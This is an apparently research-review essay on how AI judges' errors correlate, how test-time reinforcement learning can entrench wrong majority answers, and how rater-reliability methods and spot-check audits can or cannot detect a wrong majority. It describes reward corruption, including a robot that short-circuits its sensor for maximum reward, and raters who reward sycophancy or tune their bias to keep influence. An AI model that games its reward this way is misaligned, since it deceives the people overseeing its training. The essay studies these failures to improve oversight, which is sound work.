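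All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. "Wrong" means that the judges disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors may be the humans'. But human error can't be the whole explanation, because the judges' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

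Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers can exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set. A majority vote will usually score lower, because it also fails when only a few models are right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together or how often its majority is right.

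Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less similar model's error rate is instead 25%, joint acceptance rises to 9.5%.

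Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Mixing families lowered joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for leaderboards that average the scores of several AI judges. However many judges the leaderboard uses, the winner's score stays inflated by an amount proportional to σ√ρ, where σ is the size of the judges' biases and ρ is how strongly those biases correlate. Halving the correlation reduces this remaining inflation by 29%, but using judges with biases 41% larger would cancel the benefit.

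Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They presented claims in contradictory pairs, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the setting, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted, after a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes. It misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

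Repeated votes from the same judge add even less than votes from related models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on a difficult set of comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated votes by the Qwen3 judges had a correlation of at least 0.94, so five votes were worth barely more than one independent vote.

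### Training on a model's own majority

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) relies on just this kind of vote. Zuo and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a way to train a model on problems that have no answer key. It works as follows:

1. The model samples many answers to a problem, typically 64.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
3. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
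4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model starts again at step 1.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if the wrong answer keeps winning and each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5.

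| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that the right answer wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | practically zero |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | practically zero |

The first vote matters most. If the right answer wins it by luck, the odds become even and either answer can take over. After a single loss, the right answer has almost no chance of recovering, although the model still gives it 31% of the time.

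The same process helps when the right answer starts with 60% of the model's answers. If six of ten problems start 60–40 in favour of the right answer and four start 60–40 against it, average accuracy begins at 52% and approaches 60%. A developer would see a gain of about 8 points, even though the model had almost stopped giving the right answer on four of the problems.

A wrong pseudo-label does less damage at first when there are more than two possible answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) point out in *CoRE* that a model's errors often scatter. If 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, which becomes the pseudo-label, 35% give other wrong answers, and 25% are right, training correctly withholds the reward from the 35%. But it also withholds it from the 25% that are right, so the most common wrong answer still gains on the right one.

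A developer could not reliably avoid this by training only on problems where the samples strongly agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement predicts accuracy by drawing 50 answers at a time to each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed this strongly less often, and the majority was wrong in 36% of the cases where they did. Stronger agreement made a correct answer more likely for every model tested, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a stronger one would have fewer wrong majorities on these questions, but agreement would still not identify the ones that remained.

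### Gains and losses on individual problems

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through TTRL on three small models. Across the three, the models were already stably right on 44.5% of problems before training. They learned to solve another 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. On the rest, their answers mostly stayed wrong or changed only slightly.

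The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Problems degraded | Problems learned | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

The Llama model's headline score rose by 8 points even though it got worse on more than half of the problems. How often a model's first votes were right is a better explanation for the pattern than its size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model degraded less than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Qwen3-4B was stably right on 74.4% of the problems from the start, so most of its pseudo-labels were correct.

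Lin and colleagues describe the gains from TTRL as largely "an illusion of learning", which seems too harsh. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 36 points although it learned only 0.4% of the problems, so nearly all of the gain came from more reliably giving answers it could already produce. Someone who asks the model a question only once benefits from that reliability.

Many of the losses on the "degraded" problems must have been partial, with the model still giving the right answer some of the time. Even if the Llama model had solved every other problem, it would have needed to be right 11% of the time on the degraded ones to score 52.1%.

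On the problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. The 60–40 example can't explain this, because in it an answer that wins early usually keeps winning. It treats each problem separately, whereas real training changes one network that answers all of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems damages the model's answers to easier ones.

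### The flip rate as a warning sign

The flip rate is the share of problems whose pseudo-label changes from one training step to the next. A developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. It tends to be high early in training, before one answer dominates, and then collapses. Lin and colleagues found that this collapse happened before the models' scores visibly diverged. For the Llama model on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and only 3.3% after it collapsed.

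In the 60–40 example, two successive votes would differ about 10% of the time at the start and about 0.1% of the time after one round of training. Both figures are the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. A developer can therefore tell from a falling flip rate that one answer is taking over and that little time remains to intervene, but not whether that answer is wrong. The flip rate also can't reveal a wrong answer that starts with 95% of the samples, because that pseudo-label never flips.

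### Remedies that use only the model's samples

Lin and colleagues built the flip rate into a method called TTRL-Guard, which makes three changes. It reduces rewards while a problem's pseudo-label is unstable. It gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include the right answer in the 60–40 example. And once one answer dominates a problem that used to be contested, it often skips training on that problem. The method protects losing answers whether or not they are right, so it also makes right answers slower to replace wrong ones. In the experiments, TTRL-Guard still raised the average score across four mathematics benchmarks by 2 to 5 points over ordinary TTRL. On the Llama model, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% (the starting figure differs from the one in the table).

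Wang and colleagues, whose formula separates a wrong population majority from an unlucky sample, designed a method that deals only with unlucky samples. The method, PC-Dr.DPO, pairs sampled answers that match the pseudo-label with ones that don't, and treats the matching answer as preferred. When a vote is close, a fresh sample might reverse it, so the method updates more cautiously by giving more weight to pairs in which the current model already ranks the preferred answer higher. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But when 95% of samples give the same wrong answer, the method treats the vote as very reliable and trains on it with little caution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong population majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

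Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, sometimes lets a minority answer win. It links samples that give the same final answer, and makes the links stronger when the reasoning is similar and when the model assigned a high probability to the text it wrote. Each group of matching answers starts with a weight proportional to its size, and a repeated calculation then shifts weight towards groups with strong links. If a wrong group has *m* samples and a right group has *n*, the right group wins only if its links are more than (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) times as strong as the wrong group's. This factor is 1.5 for a split of 19 to 13 and 3.3 for a split of 24 to 8.

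Similar reasoning alone rarely makes up such a difference, but the model's confidence can if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model is systematically confident in its errors, using confidence makes the right answer less likely to be chosen. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for ordinary majority voting. Its advantage was as large as 7.5 points in some cases, but in others it did worse, for example by 4 points with a small mathematics model on GPQA.

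### Checking answers by running code

Ordinary TTRL and these three remedies learn only from what the model already produces. T³RL, introduced in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), adds outside information. A second language model translates each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the sampled answer, that sample counts as several votes instead of one.

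Suppose that 38 of 64 samples give the wrong answer and 26 give the right one. A check verifies 12 of the right samples and 2 of the wrong ones, and each verified sample counts as five votes instead of one. The right answer then gets 14 + 60 = 74 votes and the wrong one gets 36 + 10 = 46, so training strengthens the right answer even though most samples were wrong.

Checking a solution with a short Python program works well for calculation errors, but less well when the solution misreads the problem, because the program can repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer. The model that writes the program can also make the same errors as the model that wrote the solution. Many questions, such as why veins look blue, can't be settled by running a short program.

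T³RL improved average scores by 1.5 to 2.9 points over ordinary TTRL on five models. The gains were larger on harder problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%.

The table sets the four methods side by side.

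| Method | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard (Lin and colleagues) | Samples and the history of votes | 2.1 to 5.1 points above ordinary TTRL on average, three models |
| PC-Dr.DPO (Wang and colleagues) | Samples and the size of the majority | Matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings |
| CoRE (Mehrish and Vascon) | Samples, their reasoning and the model's confidence | 1.3 points above ordinary TTRL on average, seven models |
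| T³RL (Liao and colleagues) | Samples and the results of running code | 1.5 to 2.9 points above ordinary TTRL on average, five models |

Code execution doesn't stand out in these figures, although it is the only remedy that uses evidence independent of the vote. But the studies used different mixtures of models and benchmarks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters in Lin and colleagues' tests and 1 to 4 billion in Liao and colleagues' tests. Larger models start with more correct majorities on these benchmarks, which should reduce the damage there, but these experiments don't show what would happen on problems that are hard for them.

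Some of the benchmarks are also very small. TTRL-Guard's most striking result, a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1% on a 30-problem test, or between two and three more problems solved.

Reported scores for ordinary TTRL also differ between papers. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both start from an untrained score of 43.9%, but after ordinary TTRL, Lin's group reports 52.1% and Liao's reports 61.6%. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the improvement from either group's own remedy on this benchmark, which was 5.2 points for Lin's TTRL-Guard and 1.7 for Liao's T³RL. Liao's score for ordinary TTRL is even higher than Lin's score for TTRL-Guard, which was 57.3%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since Liao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.1 points for their figure. For Qwen3-4B on the same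 benchmark, the two baselines are less than a point apart. Each remedy's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline in its own paper, and the published scores can't establish which of the four remedies works best.

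## Why evaluators' reports alone cannot show that the majority is wrong

A majority vote ignores who gave each judgement. A developer who keeps track of that can identify evaluators who often disagree with everyone else and are probably unreliable. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1970s. It works well if most evaluators are usually right, but it can't test whether they are.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

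Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patients' records. Their method estimates how often each observer errs, even when nobody knows the true answers. The model has three sets of unknowns, as Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to a statistics program, explains. These are the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how likely each rater is to give each answer to an item of a given category. The usual way to fit it is a loop:

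1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With two possible answers, simple algebra can replace the loop. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, define a rater's reliability θ as twice their accuracy minus 1, so a perfect rater scores 1, a guesser 0, and someone who is always wrong −1. Let C be how often two raters agree minus how often they disagree. If raters err independently, C is the product of their reliabilities, and three raters are enough to work out each one's reliability:

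θₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ / Cᵢⱼ.

Suppose raters A, B and C judge thousands of pairs of responses.

| Raters | Agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

For rater A, θ² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's reliability is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Dividing A's agreement scores with B and C by 0.8 gives reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. Two raters would not have been enough, because an agreement score of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%.

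The best way to combine the votes is then to weight each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right only 20% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

### The mirror-image solution

The number 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. Starting from that, the same table gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Any set of yes-or-no reports fits two opposite solutions equally well. Flipping every true answer and changing every rater's accuracy from p to 1 − p leaves the probability of the reports unchanged. For example, a 90% accurate rater says "yes" with probability 0.9 when the true answer is "yes", and a 10% accurate rater says "yes" with the same probability when the true answer is "no". Collecting more judgements makes the estimates in both solutions more precise, but it doesn't make either solution more likely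 than the other.

Knowing how common each true answer is could show which of the two solutions is correct. A doctor who knows from other evidence that 5% of patients have a disease can reject a solution in which 95% have it. But when raters compare two responses in random order, the better response comes first half the time in both solutions, so knowing this rate does not help choose between them.

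Users of the method must therefore add an assumption. Bonald and Combes assume that the average reliability is positive and that at least three raters do better or worse than guessing. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists other common assumptions, such as that every worker is at least 50% accurate, or only that one particular worker is. If the developer knows that rater A beats chance, the 90%, 80% and 70% solution must be right, even if the developer knows nothing about B or C.

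The assumption that annotators are usually right is often a setting in the software. Stan's guide suggests a prior (a starting belief that the data then adjust) that favours annotators who do better than chance. For two categories, its suggested values imply an expected accuracy of 83%. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its search from error rates near zero, on the assumption that most annotators are consistent. This starting point led to a better fit on held-out data than the best of 30 random ones. That supports using it to find a solution, but it isn't evidence that annotators are usually right, because the mirror image of any solution fits equally well.

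The method can do far more damage than a plain vote if the raters' average accuracy is not above 50%, as it assumes. Suppose two of five raters are 90% accurate and the other three are 20% accurate. Their average accuracy is 48%, so a developer who assumes it is above 50% will pick the mirror-image solution, in which the two good raters are 10% accurate and the other three are 80% accurate.

| Method | Correct answers |
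|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41% |
| Dawid–Skene, true reliabilities | 97% |
| Dawid–Skene, mirror image | 3% |

When most evaluators are wrong, Dawid–Skene extracts nearly all the information in their votes but infers the opposite of the truth. If the consensus method in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated sweep was Dawid–Skene, this would explain why it worked with 20% biased evaluators but had collapsed by the time 60% were biased.

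The right solution is also hard to choose when raters are barely better than chance on average. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed to choose it can grow with the inverse square of the raters' total reliability, so halving that total can require four times as many items.

Assuming that raters beat chance isn't always enough, because the method also assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose each rater prefers the more confident response 90% of the time, and the more confident response is better 60% of the time. The raters are then 58% accurate. But they agree with each other as often as independent raters who are 90% accurate would, so the method estimates their accuracy at 90%. With enough raters, it picks the more confident response almost every time, so its answers are right only about 60% of the time.

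### Two worlds with the same reports

The mirror image is an example of a general method for proving that something can't be learned. The method is to describe two possible worlds that produce the same observations but require different actions. A learner that sees only those observations must behave the same way in both worlds, so it does badly in at least one.

Suppose ten evaluators score the two responses to the blue-vein prompt. Three give the correction 7 points and the agreeing response 4, and seven give the reverse. These scores are possible whether the three are truthful or the seven are. A person can settle the question by reading about optics, but a learning system that receives only scores cannot.

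Suppose the system gives the correction with probability q. If the correction is really better, the system loses an average of 3(1 − q) points of true reward per round. If the agreeing response is better, it loses an average of 3q. The two losses add up to 3, so one of them is at least 1.5. The same holds for any rule, including one that adapts to the scores as they come in, because the scores are the same in both cases.

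In general, let Δ be the difference in true reward between the two actions, μ the share of rounds that fall in the disputed contexts, and T the number of rounds. In one of the worlds,

latent regret ≥ ½ΔμT.

If 2% of prompts are like the blue-vein one, the loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least 300 points over 10,000 rounds. Always following the majority loses nothing in one world and 600 points in the other, while tossing a coin loses 300 on average in both.

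### The theorem and its proof

These two worlds demonstrate that scores alone cannot show that the majority is wrong. A developer who already suspects that truthful evaluators are outnumbered may still be able to tell which world is real, because if they are outnumbered, the seven cannot be right.

The main theorem in Ghasemi and Crowley's follow-up paper is meant to rule out detecting a wrong majority from feedback alone. It states that for any share of truthful evaluators below one half, there are two worlds, both with a truthful minority, that have identical feedback but different best actions. Any method that relies only on the feedback therefore has latent regret of at least ¼ΔμT in one of them.

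The printed proof doesn't establish this. It gives the liars fixed scores that are the same in both worlds. With three truthful evaluators and seven liars, the scores for the blue-vein prompt would be as follows, with the correction's score first:

| Evaluators | Correction is better | Agreeing response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Three truthful | 7 and 4 | 4 and 7 |
| Seven liars | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |

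When the agreeing response is better, the liars happen to tell the truth and all ten evaluators agree. When the correction is better, the panel splits three to seven. A learner can tell these two cases apart by checking whether the evaluators disagree.

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that the feedback stays the same if the truth and the liars' scores flip together. But their proof has already fixed the liars' scores, so they can't flip. Even if they did, the feedback would visibly change, because seven evaluators would favour the agreeing response in one case and the correction in the other. The proof makes it random which evaluators are the liars, but this hides only their identity, not the number of evaluators on each side.

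The theorem is true, and a small change repairs its proof. In the repaired proof, only some of the untruthful evaluators report the mirror image of the truth, and the rest give everything the same rating.

| Evaluators | Correction's score | Agreeing response's score | If the correction is better | If the agreeing response is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 7 | 4 | Truthful | Mirror image |
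| Three | 4 | 7 | Mirror image | Truthful |
| Four | 10 | 10 | Uninformative | Uninformative |

Now every evaluator gives the same scores in both worlds, with the same noise, and exactly three of the ten are truthful in each. The construction works for any truthful share up to one half. Above that, too few evaluators remain to form a mirror-image group of equal size, so one half is the right limit for the theorem.

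The theorem's bound is also weaker than necessary. The printed proof averages the losses in the two worlds, which gives ½Δ per round, and then halves the result again without a reason. The correct bound is the ½ΔμT given earlier.

Bonald and Combes had used a very similar pair of worlds a decade earlier. In theirs, two reliable workers and two equally unreliable ones swap roles between the worlds, while everyone else is close to guessing. The closer the others are to guessing, the more data it takes to tell the worlds apart, and if they only guess, no amount of data is enough.

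In the repaired example the consensus is a tie, so it isn't strictly a case of a wrong majority. With only two responses, a majority can't be wrong in both worlds, because the response it prefers is the better one in one of them. With a third response, it can. Suppose the four remaining evaluators give 7 points to an evasive answer that deserves 4, and 4 points to each of the others, while the other six score the evasive answer correctly. The evasive answer then gets the most first choices and the highest mean, and this consensus is wrong in both worlds. A developer who learned that the consensus was wrong would still not know whether to correct the user or agree.

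Most evaluators can be wrong without conspiring. Of ten raters, three might know the answer, three might share the misconception, and four might not read the responses. Ghasemi and Crowley simulate a similar panel of ten, in which two evaluators are honest, three invert the true reward in half of all contexts, and five give about the top score to everything.

In that simulation, a method that used the median of the scores did even worse than one that used the scores with no such protection. Ghasemi and Crowley present this as empirical confirmation of the theorem, but it shows only that two particular methods fail, which is a much weaker claim than that every method must fail.

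### What escapes the theorem

Suppose the developer knows that exactly three of the ten evaluators are truthful and that the other seven all lie in the same way. The panel then splits three to seven, and the developer should believe the three. The developer can identify the truth from the reports, even though the majority is wrong, because the developer knows something about the evaluators that isn't in the reports.

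This depends on the liars acting as one bloc. If only four of the seven liars rate everything alike, the two sides are equal and the advantage disappears. The developer must also know the number of truthful evaluators fairly exactly for it to help. In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated panel, two truthful evaluators face three liars in the disputed contexts, so a developer who thought three were truthful would believe the wrong group.

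A developer may also have good reason to think that one world is more likely than the other. The theorem guarantees a large loss in one of them but doesn't show how probable that world is. If raters are right on 95% of prompts like this one, following the majority loses only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points per round on average, compared with 1.5 for tossing a coin. But the scores are equally likely in both worlds, so even after a million of them the odds are still 19 to 1 that the majority is right. The 95% estimate has to come from another source, such as a test with known answers.

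Assumptions about the true reward can also help. Ghasemi and Crowley's theorem allows the true reward to change in the disputed contexts while staying the same everywhere else. But the algorithm in the same paper assumes that each action's reward is a linear function of the context's features, and a linear function usually can't change in only one region. If an evaluator reports such a reward truthfully in half of the contexts and inverts it in the rest, no single linear function fits the scores. A developer who knows that the reward is linear and that some informative evaluators are truthful everywhere can identify these contextual liars from their scores.

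The impossibility returns if the liars invert the reward in every context, because an inverted linear function is also linear. The quality of a chatbot's answers also probably doesn't follow so simple a rule. Still, facts constrain one another. Raters who believe that the blood in veins is blue may also know that blood drawn from a vein is dark red, and a system that detected the conflict would have evidence against the first belief.

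The theorem covers only scores, but evaluators can provide other information. For example, asking them to predict how others will answer can sometimes reveal an unpopular truth, provided that those who know it also know it is unpopular.

### A short list instead of one answer

Even when the reports can't identify the truth, they can rule out most alternatives. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study datasets in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and the rest could be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. They begin with the same tie. If half the data is fake, it could be an exact copy of the genuine data shifted elsewhere, and nobody could tell which half was genuine. They then ask whether such symmetries are the only real obstacle.

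In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers instead of one, and guarantees that at least one of them is close to the truth. The idea is that fake data resembling the genuine data can move the estimate only a little, while fake data that is very different forms a separate cluster, which the learner can list as another candidate.

The list is short because each candidate needs support from about as many data points as there are genuine ones. If three of the ten evaluators are truthful, the panel can contain at most three separate groups of three, so the liars can add at most two false candidates. In the repaired example, these would be the mirror image and the view that everything deserves a 10. In general, the list has roughly 1/α entries.

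For the exact result, treat each evaluator's scores on d prompts as a point in d dimensions. Charikar and colleagues assume that the genuine points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction around the true mean. If there are at least d/α points in all, then with high probability some candidate lies within a distance of

constant × σ√(ln(2/α)/α)

from that mean. The distance doesn't grow with the number of prompts. With α = 0.3 it is about 2.5σ times the constant. A single truthful evaluator's scores on 400 prompts would typically be about 20σ away, because the errors on different prompts add up.

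The price is a lot of data. With 400 prompts and 30% truthful evaluators, the theorem needs over 1,300 people to score all 400. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a crowd that rates items while a manager checks a few of them personally. They prove that neither the manager's work nor each rater's has to grow with the size of the crowd. But a fixed amount can still be large. If 30% of raters are reliable, half the items are good, and the manager accepts 10% bad items in the final selection, the main term of their formula gives about 200 checks for the manager and 740,000 ratings for each rater. (This leaves out constants and logarithms, and it is a worst-case guarantee, so a real project might need far fewer.)

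The reports narrow the possibilities to a short list, but choosing from it takes some outside information. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of verified data points needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a handful might be enough for three candidates.

When different evaluators are truthful on different topics, the developer needs verified cases from every topic. A single list of three candidates is enough only if the same three people are right about everything. Otherwise, each topic needs its own list, and ten topics with three candidates each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

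### Corrupted rewards and cross-checking

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues applied the mirror-image argument to a model that has no panel, only a single, possibly corrupt reward signal. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect the shower reward, but it could just as well suspect the reward for baking cakes, because the signal contains no evidence for one suspicion over the other.

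Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible. For each world with true reward R, there is another with true reward 1 − R, in which a different pattern of corruption produces the same signal. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. No policy can therefore reduce the worst-case regret below half of the maximum, a result called a no-free-lunch theorem.

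Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can persist even when corruption is rare. In one of their constructions, at most two states are corrupt, most states have a decent true reward, and the agent can move freely between them. With 100 states, an agent that carefully estimates the true reward from the signal can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the worst case. It settles on a corrupt state that is nearly worthless, while the other corrupt state is the best one but looks like the worst. Similarly, a small divergence region is dangerous because optimisation can lead a policy into it.

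Optimising less reduces this danger. Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, choosing at random among the options that look good instead of always taking the best-looking one. Suppose 50 of the 100 states show a reward of at least 0.5. At most two of them are corrupt, so picking one of the 50 at random gives an average true reward of at least 0.48. The method needs many good options and few corrupt ones, so it helps little when the choice is between agreeing and correcting.

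Their other remedy is to get information about each state from several sources. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if corruption makes the reward look high, the agent has no other evidence to contradict it. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn about a state while in a different one, for example from a story or by watching an expert.

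They prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if at most q sources are corrupt and each state meets one of two conditions:

- A source that is known to be safe reports on the state.
- More than 2q sources report on it.

The safe source serves the same purpose as the one worker whom the Dawid–Skene user knows to be better than chance, but it must meet a much higher standard. If at most q sources are corrupt and there are more than 2q in total, the honest ones all agree and outnumber the corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Nine evaluators are therefore enough when up to four may be corrupt, but the developer needs fifteen when up to seven may be, and a panel of ten then offers no guarantee.

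Cross-checking works only when the developer can put a limit on the number of corrupt sources. Everitt and colleagues point out that without a limit, an agent can't distinguish a world in which no source is corrupt from one in which all of them are corrupt in a consistent way. They consider a limit natural for faulty sensors, where a fault in one place needn't affect readings elsewhere. They say other assumptions would probably fit better for people who misjudge things systematically.

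## Using spot checks to learn whom to trust, and where

Verified cases are usually too scarce to train on alone, but a developer can use them to test the evaluators. If ten people have scored the same response, auditing it once shows how far each person's score was from the truth. The developer can then give more weight to the accurate evaluators on thousands of cases that nobody has verified.

### One trust weight per evaluator

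Ghasemi and Crowley call their version of this idea Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA). Every evaluator starts with the same trust weight, and the agent learns from the weighted average of their scores. In the main experiments, an audit follows 10% of the agent's steps at random. It reveals what the paper calls an "axiom", a fact that can be checked without asking the evaluators, such as a safety rule. Each evaluator's weight then changes:

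new weight = old weight × e^(−η × error).

The error is the distance between the evaluator's score and the audited value, and η sets how quickly trust falls. The agent then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

In the blue-vein example, the agreeing response deserved 4 points, and the five raters gave it 8, 10, 9, 10 and 3. Suppose η is 0.1 and every audited case is similar, with the same scores.

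| Audits | Weight of the accurate rater | Agreeing response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 28% | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 46% | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 92% | 3.4 | 6.1 |

After three audits the correction has the higher score, although four of the five raters still favour the other response.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called informational dominance. On the audited facts, every truthful evaluator must have a smaller average error than every biased one, by at least a margin γ. After n audits, the biased evaluators' total weight is then at most

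(number of biased evaluators / number of truthful ones) × e^(−ηγn).

With 80% biased evaluators and ηγ = 0.25, the ratio of biased to truthful weight after n audits is 4 × e^(−0.25n), which falls to 1% after about 24 audits. The printed formula counts time steps, but the weights change only at audits, so at a 10% audit rate this takes about 240 steps. The truthful evaluators needn't be a majority, because a larger biased group only raises the starting ratio. Going from 80% to 99% biased adds about 13 audits.

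### Three simulated tests

In the gridworld with the lava and the candy square, an audit reveals the true −50 when the agent steps into lava. The biased 80% report −1, so their error is 49. At the chosen rate of η = 0.5, one audit like this divides their weight by more than 40 billion. Unlike the agents trained on the mean or the median, the ESA agent learned to avoid the candy after a short adjustment period.

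The hopping robot gave a similar result. With 80% of evaluators penalising speed, an ordinary agent learned to stand still. The ESA agent reached a speed above 2, about as fast as an agent trained on the true reward. An agent that imitated the majority scored about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for ESA.

This test is less convincing than it looks. The paper describes the audit as a check on whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but its list of settings gives the audit signal as the true reward. If the list is right, the agent received about 5,000 true rewards in 50,000 steps and might have learned to hop from those alone. The paper doesn't compare ESA with an agent trained only on audits.

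In the ten-action bandit with 80% biased evaluators, where Dawid–Skene had failed, ESA's latent regret grew more and more slowly. When all the evaluators were truthful, ESA did only slightly worse than the other methods. Its performance declined gradually as the audits became noisier.

Ghasemi and Crowley also report that when every evaluator is biased, ESA stops relying on any of them and chooses at random. The printed algorithm can't do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after each audit. It would shift weight to whichever evaluators were least wrong, and a developer who looked only at the weights might think those evaluators were reliable.

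### Honest only where the audits fall

The lava audits identify the evaluators who lie about the candy only because those evaluators also lie about the lava. Suppose the 80% told the truth about the lava but still reported +10 for the candy. The audits would not distinguish them from the truthful 20%, so all the weights would stay equal. The candy's weighted score would then be about 8 instead of −0.1, and the agent would avoid the lava but go for the candy.

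The same thing can happen with language models. Arithmetic and dates are easy to audit, but a rater's accuracy on them is weak evidence of whether the rater will reward flattery. A rater could pass every such audit and have their judgments keep full weight on personal advice, where sycophancy is hardest to verify. The assumption of informational dominance concerns only how evaluators compare on audited facts, so it can hold while the learned reward is wrong on everything that wasn't audited.

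### The "truthful equilibrium"

In another bandit test, biased evaluators could adjust how much they lied to keep their influence, and their bias fell to nearly zero. Ghasemi and Crowley call this a truthful Nash equilibrium, meaning that no evaluator could gain by lying more. Their theorem proves only that an evaluator will lose weight if its average bias is above 2σ, and it guarantees nothing about smaller biases. Here σ is the average size of the audit's own error.

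That allows errors large enough to reverse a close choice. If σ is 1 point, the theorem doesn't rule out evaluators who add 2 points to the agreeing response and subtract 2 from the correction, which turns true rewards of 4 and 7 into 6 and 5.

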